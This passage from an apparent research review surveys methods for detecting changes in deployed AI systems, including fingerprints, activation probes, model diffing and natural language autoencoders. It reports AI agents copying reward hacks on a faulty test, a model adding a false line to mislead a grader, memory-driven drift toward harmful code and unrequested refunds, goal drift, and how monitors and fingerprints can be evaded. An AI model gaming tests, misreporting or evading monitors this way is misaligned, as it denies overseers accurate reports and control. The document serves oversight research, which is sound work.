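A mismatch is good evidence that the system's responses to the chosen inputs have changed, but weak evidence of a new strategy, because many harmless changes have the same effect. Log-probability tracking, for example, can't distinguish a model update from a change of chips or server software. On one endpoint monitored with this method, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it split text into tokens. Operators using the most sensitive detectors should expect most alarms to have harmless causes like these.

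A larger distance doesn't reliably indicate a more important change either. Wang and colleagues tested three Hermes models, made by applying the same chat-style fine-tuning to different base models. Each one's tool choices stayed closer to its own base than to the other two, so training that gives a model a new conversational style may barely move this fingerprint. But switching a calendar request between equivalent tools can produce a large distance and make no difference to the user.

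An operator can learn a little more by checking which inputs the system now responds to differently. AgentProv's distance is a sum over its 20 situations, so the operator can easily see which ones contributed most. If the operator has the weights, comparing the two versions' raw token scores can reveal more and help identify what changed. Otherwise, a quick fingerprint is useful for deciding when to run a slower test, such as a set of questions about the system's dispositions.

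### What a match proves

A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a fingerprint covers only the inputs in it. In the Hopper experiment, researchers trained the copy to give the same actions as the original in all five chosen states, but its reward was still 10% lower.

Wang and colleagues produced a clearer case on purpose by training a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The test could not tell the two models apart in those situations, but it could in 12 new ones. A quiet change of strategy would not be designed to pass the test, but the test could miss it by chance if the change doesn't affect the system's response to any test input. Keeping some inputs private and replacing them regularly helps against deliberate imitation, but it helps less against chance misses unless the new inputs cover different kinds of situation.

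A change that affects only a few requests is as hard to detect with a fingerprint as with a pooled live rate. If a share f of requests gets the new behaviour, the squared distance shrinks to f² of its full size. A strategy used on 2% of requests would leave 0.04% of the full squared distance, too little to detect with any realistic number of samples. In AgentProv's tests, even a provider that answered half the requests with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini and the rest with GPT-4o passed as GPT-4o.

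The system prompt presents a more basic problem. The reactions in the last table count as false alarms if the question is whether someone has replaced the weights. But the prompt is part of the carried state, so an operator who wants to know whether the agent now acts differently may want an alarm when the prompt changes. It seems to follow that a fingerprint designed to ignore the system prompt may also miss a strategy that comes from context, though this is an inference, since Wang and colleagues tested for replaced models and not for new strategies. For example, the customer-service agent that came to offer unrequested refunds has nothing in its memory about calendar tools, so its AgentProv fingerprint could well stay the same. If the auditor sends the test requests straight to the model's API, the agent's memory isn't loaded, so the fingerprint can't reflect the new strategy.

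Two projects on coding agents suggest ways to measure strategy more directly. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that two agents can produce the same correct patch by different procedures. It gives agents small, paired coding tasks that reveal whether they check their changes, how they respond when a command fails, and which requirement they follow when the instructions and the tests conflict. The tasks are meant to identify the model behind an agent, but an operator could also use them to compare versions. The comparison would reveal if an agent had stopped checking its work, even if its patches still passed.

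*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) identifies coding agents from their sequences of actions. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on tasks that were not in the training data, so the sequences seem to reflect an agent's general style of work. Some of the patterns can also be interpreted directly. For one agent, 43% of runs contained five or more edits in a row, and 80% of those runs failed, compared with 59% of runs without such a streak. A rise in long editing streaks would therefore give an operator something specific to investigate, unlike a shift in the log-probabilities after the letter "x".

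## Reading the internals of an updated model

Anyone who has a model's weights from before and after an update can compare the two versions' internal computations as well as their outputs. For each token it reads, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers at every layer, called *activations*. Many traits and topics seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. An operator can measure whether the update shifted the activations along a direction already known to be a concern, or can first find how they shifted and then try to interpret the change.

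### Turning a trait into a number

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, build one direction for each trait they want to track. For harmlessness, they write five system prompts that tell the model to be safe and responsible and five that tell it the opposite, and pair each with 30 varied questions. They record the activations at the last token of the input, just before the model starts to answer, which gives 150 lists of numbers for each side. The trait direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

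d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

For each later checkpoint k, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations into h̄ₖ, and project that average onto the direction:

sₖ = h̄ₖ · d

drift = sₖ − s₀

Here s₀ is the score of the model before fine-tuning.

As an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the harmless average minus the harmful average is (3, 4). Dividing by the length of that difference, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If the reference version's average activation is (10, 5), its score is 6 + 4 = 10. A checkpoint at (8, 4) scores 8, so it has drifted 2 units towards the harmful side. A checkpoint at (6, 8) scores 10, the same as the reference version, although its activations have moved further. The score measures only movement along d, so an operator who measures harmlessness alone could miss a large change in something else.

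A direction built this way might reflect the wording of the prompts more than the trait. To guard against this, Nghiem and colleagues add each direction to the model's activations while it generates answers, a technique called *steering*. They then choose the layer where steering changes the answers most without making them incoherent.

The forerunner of this method is the *persona vector*, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait such as evil. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to monitor, predict and reduce the personality shifts that fine-tuning can cause.

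### Seven traits at once

Nghiem and colleagues track honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence together to catch *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Training on harmful medical advice had this effect on Kaplan's models.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every ten training steps. GPT-4o graded each checkpoint's answers to a standard set of questions, and they called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They used four training sets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly benign mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. For each model, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees)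 to predict the misalignment rate from the seven drift scores. They then tested the forests on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other training sets.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Drift along the main axis of the seven-trait space | 18.9% | 4.8% |
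| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

In the first row, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the 6% line, so they were more premature than wrong. The choice of traits matters, because a monitor using seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

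One summary number is not enough. Two runs of the same LLaMA model drifted about equally far along the main axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%. The two runs could be distinguished by using all seven scores together.

Harmless training can also make a model drift a long way. In a further test, the researchers took a set of dangerous advice about extreme sports, had GPT-4o write harmless answers to the same prompts, and trained each model on one version or the other. LLaMA drifted 72% as far on the harmless answers as on the dangerous ones, and Qwen drifted 65% as far. The harmless runs ended with at most 0.46% misaligned answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% in the dangerous runs. An alarm based on the size of the drift could easily have gone off for both. The seven-trait monitor, which also uses the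 pattern of the drift, flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

These are very good results for conditions close to the calibration runs. Elsewhere the monitor needs recalibrating, and sometimes that is not enough:

- The runs above trained only LoRA's small added matrices. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the same monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The drift that had taken about 60 steps to build up now levelled off within ten.
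- On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Calibrating it on the larger model's own runs reduced this to 16.4%.
- When a run started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor failed to detect the problem, and recalibration did not restore a comparable balance of misses and false alarms.

The last case is serious for an operator because it means the reference version must be sound to begin with. Calibration also requires examples of the model going bad. Without the three sets of harmful advice, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, but it missed 68% when the extreme-sports data was removed too. All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether the same geometry appears under reinforcement learning, which is how Composer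 got its habits.

### Scoring reward hacking as the model writes

Trait scores describe a checkpoint as a whole. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, score individual replies while the model is still producing them. They trained one copy of each of three models on ordinary instructions and another copy on examples of reward hacking. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features out of a large set, turned each token's activations into features. A simple classifier then learned to tell the two copies apart. If z is the compressed list of features for one token at one layer, the classifier gives

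p = σ(w · z + b)

where w and b are learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor averages p over the tokens of the reasoning or the answer, then over the layers, and flags the reply if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested this activation probe on held-out copies trained on data in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were reward hacks. They compared its results with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged replies that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged. A perfect monitor scores 1, and the probe scored between 0.76 and 0.95. The lowest score was for Llama with 5% reward hacks, the kind of mild contamination that a quiet change would resemble.

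The probe may have learned in part to recognise a model's training history, because during its training every token from the hack-trained copy counted as hacking, including tokens in honest stretches. That would be useful for spotting a changed version but less useful for deciding which replies to review. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, since a hack that looks fine in the finished text could fool it too.

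Asking the models to reason before answering raised the internal score for Llama and Falcon copies trained on data with 5% or 10% reward hacks, but had a weaker or opposite effect on Qwen. In Kaplan's tests, reasoning made a shifted Qwen model's answers look better. The first result concerns activations and the second concerns answers, so neither predicts the other, but both are reasons to monitor each reasoning setting separately.

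Activation probes take little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a reviewer model and an investigative agent.

### Reading the difference between two versions

Nobody at OpenAI would have thought to build a direction for goblins. To find changes like that one, an operator needs *model diffing*, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed between them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, present a method called the *activation-difference lens*. They run the old and the new model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and, for each token position j, average the difference in activations at the middle layer:

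δⱼ = average of (h_new,j − h_old,j)

This average is often easy to interpret, even though the web texts have no connection with the subject of the fine-tuning. One way to do this is to insert δ into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and see which tokens the model outputs. Another is to steer the new model with a multiple of δ. For example, the researchers steered a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. It produced advice to triple the risk and buy high-growth stocks.

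To measure how much this helps, they gave the readings to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. With the readings and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. Without the readings, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

### Counting the tokens that an update favours

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the same kind of trace in the model's outputs. For each token v that could follow a text x, the method compares the raw scores, or *logits*, that the two versions give it:

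Δ(v, x) = new logit − old logit

At each position in a set of unrelated texts, the method lists the K tokens whose logits rose most. It then reports the tokens that appear in the most lists.

Here is an invented example with three texts, four tokens and K = 2:

| Text so far | chocolate | recipe | door | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The forecast calls for" | **+0.6** | +0.3 | 0.0 | **+0.8** |
| "She quietly opened the" | **+0.5** | +0.1 | **+0.9** | −0.2 |
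| "The meeting was about" | **+0.7** | **+0.4** | −0.1 | +0.2 |

"Chocolate" ranks first, even though it had the largest rise in only one text, because it appears in all three lists and every other token appears in only one. Someone reading the model's output would not notice the change, because a rise of 0.6 multiplies a token's probability by only about 1.8. If the old model would have predicted "chocolate" once in 100,000 tries, the new one would predict it about twice.

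Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and K = 100, which makes 30,000 lists of 100 tokens. If the lists were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token would appear about 23 times. A token that appears thousands of times therefore stands out, even if its logit never rises by much.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. The design comes from a 2025 auditing exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They taught a model false beliefs about what reward models, which score answers during training, rate highly, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to conceal those beliefs. In a single pass, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth.

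That is impressive for a method that takes no hints, but it probably overstates what an auditor would learn, because the researchers could match tokens against a list of the biases. Without the list, an auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to look at Kotlin code, but not that the model believes reward models penalise nullable types. Other matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are even vaguer.

The choice of texts affects which biases are found. Multilingual texts revealed words for colours, which fits a bias about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed a bias about stating probabilities as odds. An operator should therefore include text from its own traffic. This may matter even more for a change of strategy, which need not be tied to any subject. Composer's habit of asking questions would probably leave little trace on random web pages, but the tokens that open a question might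 well have risen at the point in a logged coding session where the reply begins.

### Why laboratory fine-tunes are easy to read

Most of the models in these tests learned from many examples on a single subject, which makes detection look easier than it is. Minder and colleagues think the readable trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its errors through a constant bias towards cakes, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the new model's activations along δ with the old model's. All three models then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. These results fit a constant bias that helps with the training examples but makes predictions worse elsewhere.

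The trace fades when the training data become more varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade was at most 2 out of 5, which means they identified little more than the broad topic. Adding ordinary text also made the models, especially Llama, learn the intended facts less well. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation-difference lens at every ratio tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data.

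Updates to deployed systems usually resemble chat training more than fine-tuning on a thousand cake recipes. Composer learns from users' sessions on all sorts of programming tasks, and an unwanted habit may account for only a small part of what each update changes. The 91% success rate is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast. Trait-space monitoring calls for similar caution because each of its fine-tuned models also learned from 1,000 examples from one narrow source.

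Minder and colleagues also compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the raw models from before chat training. The agents did about as well as before, even though the difference now included all of the chat training. If this holds more generally, an operator could still notice a recent narrow update when their reference version is many broad updates old.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

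Asking the new version what is different about it would be simpler, but this works badly without special training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a hidden tendency to discuss one topic that appeared only after a secret code. One copy, for instance, talked about American basketball if the user's message began with the right digits. When the researchers asked such copies what topic they had been trained on, the answers averaged 1.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Guesses based on the copies' replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

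The researchers then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any copy, on 4,660 copies to make each one name its own hidden topic. It scored 4.76 on 100 new copies. It did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it had not just learned to recognise the codes. No one had to know the trigger, which is a large advantage over a test battery.

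However, the adapter's range is narrow. It performed worse on Qwen copies when fine-tuning had changed all their weights, though it still performed well on Gemma copies. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise the news stories that a copy had learned, and found that each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task. To detect a new strategy this way, an operator would presumably need thousands of copies with known strategies, and an unintended strategy might still be unlike any of the known ones.

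### Translating activations into words

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need labelled examples of what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor R, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the error

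‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so the verbaliser gets a better reward for including it. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the verbaliser drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers now first train both copies on ordinary summaries, and they penalise the verbaliser for departing too far from normal language. They also checked for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

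Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early checkpoints of that model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model began writing it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. In one, "Russian" appeared even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. As with Composer's broken calls, the cause was a data-handling step.

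The audit also examined a case in which testers had rigged a coding tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum. The model reported 491, the right answer, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception only at the point where the model gave 491 in place of the tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and registered the mismatch, and they found no sign of a plan to deceive. A separate method of tracing the computation supported the conclusion that the model had already worked out the answer. In a training task examined in the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a forbidden macro and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. In this case, the explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader.

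The explanations can also reveal when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. An operator could compare these rates between two versions of a model before trusting a change in their test scores. The rates are better suited to such comparisons than to estimating how often a model recognises a test.

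Anthropic ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with 52 invented biases, the same ones later used to test Diff Mining on Llama. An auditing agent had to find the biases' common cause, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models. With the autoencoder and no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The autoencoder did not noticeably help the agent find more of the individual biases, a task Diff Mining does well. An auditor who suspects a change might therefore run Diff Mining first to find topics, then use an autoencoder to look for what connects them.

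Even with the autoencoder, the agent failed more than five times out of six. The explanations also contain made-up details. While the model was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, one explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A reader can catch such errors by checking the text, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers look for themes and for claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, which are more often true, and they try to confirm anything important by another method.

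The other obstacle is the compute required. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Training an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter open model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Cursor would have released about seven versions of Composer in that time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an autoencoder seems to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, but they haven't studied this carefully. If it does, the operator could use one autoencoder to read both the old and updated versions. But an autoencoder trained on the old version might describe anything new in the updated one in terms it learned from the old one.

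### How far developers rely on these tools

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the most direct account of how Anthropic uses tools for reading a model's internals. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

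One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitoring only the text would reveal less about how such a model reaches its decisions.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that tests of behaviour miss. The results above seem to support that assessment. Each method has found something real, but usually in a model that researchers had altered on purpose, and there is little evidence about how often any of them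 would find an accidental change.

### Whether internals give earlier warning

Researchers often say that monitoring a model's internals gives an earlier warning than monitoring its behaviour. "Earlier" can mean before the model finishes a reply, or before the point in training when it starts to misbehave. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

Within a single reply, internal signals sometimes do come first, as in the language-switching conversations. In Wilhelm and colleagues' study of reward hacking, the timing depended on the model. Llama's score was high early in its reasoning and then declined, whereas Qwen's rose towards the end. A monitor that could stop a reply would therefore have plenty of time with Llama but much less with Qwen.

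Over the course of training, the advantage mostly disappears. Nghiem and colleagues report that, in 24 dangerous runs, their monitor raised the alarm before the behavioural change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four, so the median lead was zero. The longest average lead was ten training steps, or one checkpoint, for LLaMA on risky financial advice. This is not very surprising, because the random forest learned to predict the *current* rate of misalignment. A monitor that learned to predict the rate 20 steps later might give more warning, but the study did not include one.

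Kaplan's Qwen models come closer to supporting the claim, because readings of their internals shifted at lower doses of harmful advice than their answers after reasoning did. But a test battery run with reasoning off would have detected the change just as well.

The stronger argument for trait-space monitoring is that it takes little work. After calibration, each check requires 115 prompts, with no written answers or grading. An operator could run it on every checkpoint and save the full test battery for those it flags, though at five checkpoints a day, even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm every ten days.

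### Who has the access

The methods differ in what they require from an operator:

| Method | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Trait directions | Activations from each checkpoint, and graded runs in which the model went bad |
| Reward-hacking probe | Activations during live use, and copies trained with and without hacks |
| Activation-difference lens | Activations from both versions, and the ability to alter them |
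| Diff Mining | All the logits from both versions, which must divide text into the same tokens |
| Self-description | The new version's weights, and thousands of fine-tuned copies with known changes |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations, and enough computing power to train two more copies of the model |

A company that trains its own model, as Cursor does, can in principle use all of these methods if it keeps a reference version, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. A customer of a closed model can't use any of them, because even Diff Mining, the least demanding, needs the scores of unlikely tokens, and APIs that return log-probabilities usually omit those. When a provider replaces a model without changing its name, the customer depends on the provider to run such checks and publish the results.

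Access to the weights doesn't help if the change lies elsewhere. When a strategy is stored in an agent's memory, readings of the model's internals can reflect it only if the operator takes them with that memory loaded.

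## Changes that happen in memory, in conversation or between agents

If a customer-service agent starts offering refunds because of a note in its memory, comparing its current weights with those at release will show no difference. Only its carried state has changed, and because that state is largely text, an operator can copy it, remove part of it and see whether the behaviour goes away. This is much harder to do when the behaviour is spread over billions of weights.

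### Goal drift in long conversations

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use the term *goal drift* for an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of successful rivals then pushed the agent towards profit, without ever telling it to change its goal. Each stock served one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's purchases:

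drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

Here φ is the share of available money the agent puts into stocks that serve its assigned goal. If the share is 80% in a run without pressure and 60% in a run with it, the drift is 0.2. A separate score covers inaction, such as failing to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal. Both scores measure trading behavior, so an agent can score badly because it misread its instructions or copied a pattern, without having a new goal.

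All four 2024 models in the study drifted to some degree. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably, and the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues link the drift to pattern-matching, a tendency to continue patterns already in the conversation. This tendency grew stronger as the conversation got longer.

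Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, and the drift almost disappeared. Only the old GPT-4o-mini still drifted noticeably over 30 steps. The researchers then took a recorded run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for ten more steps. They scored each step by

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in the other stocks and T is the total budget. With $70 million of $100 million in the right stocks and the rest in the wrong ones, the drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. This score depends only on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its course can return to zero. The 2025 score is cumulative and keeps counting past lapses.

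Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift and generally added to it. Models that reason before answering did better. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across all the trading tests.

In a test where the agent had to return from a temporary goal to its main one, most models invested new money in the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. An operator who monitored only purchases would have concluded that these agents had returned to their main goal.

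In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with reasoning switched. An operator who corrects a bad instruction should therefore check conversations already under way as well as new ones.

The exact rates are less informative than the pattern, because each trading test had ten runs per model and the handover under pressure used a single GPT-4o-mini history. Results in a simulated emergency room differed from those in the trading simulation. Some of the drift was just confusion, since GPT-5-mini's drift after the handover disappeared once the prompt stated clearly that the budget included stocks already held.

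### What agents learn from their own records

The coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* changed much more. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary software-repair tasks, writing down strategies as it went. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Without its notes, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and the attack succeeded in 0.6% of cases. With the notes in its context, it refused 54.4% and the attack succeeded in 20.6%. In the remaining 25%, the agent didn't refuse but the attack failed, so the success rate alone understates how much its behaviour changed.

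The same paper follows a customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated conversations, with ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started to associate refunds with good ratings. Because the researchers had tested at regular intervals, they only had to search ten rounds of logs.

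An agent can become less safe by storing experience from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, seven models collected experience only from harmless web or household tasks, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. The researchers read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the stored experience mostly described how to get things done, with little about when to stop. Retrieving more entries per task made the problem worse. When the memory also included past refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

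Memory can also alter small choices within a task that the agent otherwise does correctly. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers that its user likes to skim novels. When the agent later checks a shop's product catalogue, it sets the check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". It has chosen the right tool and made a valid call, so counting failed calls would not reveal the change.

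To measure this effect, Dabas and colleagues ran each task with no memory, with neutral memories and with memories that reveal an irrelevant preference. They calculated

Δ = r_biased − r_neutral

where r is the share of critical settings that change for the worse compared with the run without memory. Subtracting r_neutral removes the effect of simply having memories in the prompt. Across eight models, r was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with biased ones.

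These rates are worst cases, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers reassigned the memories to scenarios with no shared wording, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The software that manages an agent's memory can make the drift worse. It often stores the preference as a general rule without the personal context, so the agent can no longer tell that the preference is irrelevant.

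### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up a strategy from other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, all using models with fixed weights. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected.

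These are the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

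The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The 34% is the most worrying figure for an operator who relies on review, because the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test, and when an automatic check assigned the labels, most agents copied even a rejected one.

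Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs did not. An operator who edits a line like this in the system prompt may therefore change the agents' strategy without meaning to.

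Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on their next task. When they were given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one agent in each network always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An operator could therefore detect the spread much sooner by grouping agents by whose work they had read than by watching the overall rate. This time the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

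One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid's comparisons are strong evidence that exposure causes cheating, because the agents differed only in what they saw. The comparisons don't show how often this happens in deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

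### Removing the state to find the cause

These experiments suggest a test that an operator can run on a live agent:

1. Copy the agent's entire state, including its memory, conversation, shared records and system prompt.
2. Give the copy tasks that the agent hasn't met before, and record how often it takes the suspect action. Start each task from the same copy, so that one test can't enter the memory and influence the next.
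3. Repeat the tasks with the memory replaced, then with the conversation replaced, then with both replaced. The replacement can be an older, approved snapshot or neutral text of the same length.

Suppose the reference version of an invented service agent offers unrequested refunds in 5% of test cases, and the live agent now does so in 40%. The pattern of results indicates where to look:

| Live state | Memory replaced | Conversation replaced | Both replaced | Likely source |
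|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% | Memory |
| 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% | Conversation |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% | Either one is enough |
| 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% | The two together |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | Something else, such as the weights or system prompt |

With 84 independent tasks per condition, the standard error of the difference between 40% and 5% is about 6 percentage points, so a small test would be enough to detect the difference. If the result matches the last row, the operator can restore the old system prompt and then run the old and new versions of the model on both old and new inputs.

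The third row is the reason for replacing both parts at once. If the agent has written the same lesson in its memory and in the conversation, removing only one copy changes nothing. Vaid's experiments include a milder example. With an accepted cheat in the record, 81 of 84 agents cheated. Removing only the labels reduced this to 74, and removing only the sentence about acceptance reduced it to 68. In a separate experiment with neither, 54 of 84 cheated. That is a drop of 27, compared with 20 for the two separate drops added together.

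The replacement text should be as long as the original, because a long prompt can affect a model whatever it says. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* includes a test of this kind. The researchers removed the stored experience and lengthened the system instructions to match. The table shows how often the agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser:

| Model | Before collecting experience | With experience | Experience replaced by longer instructions |
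|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
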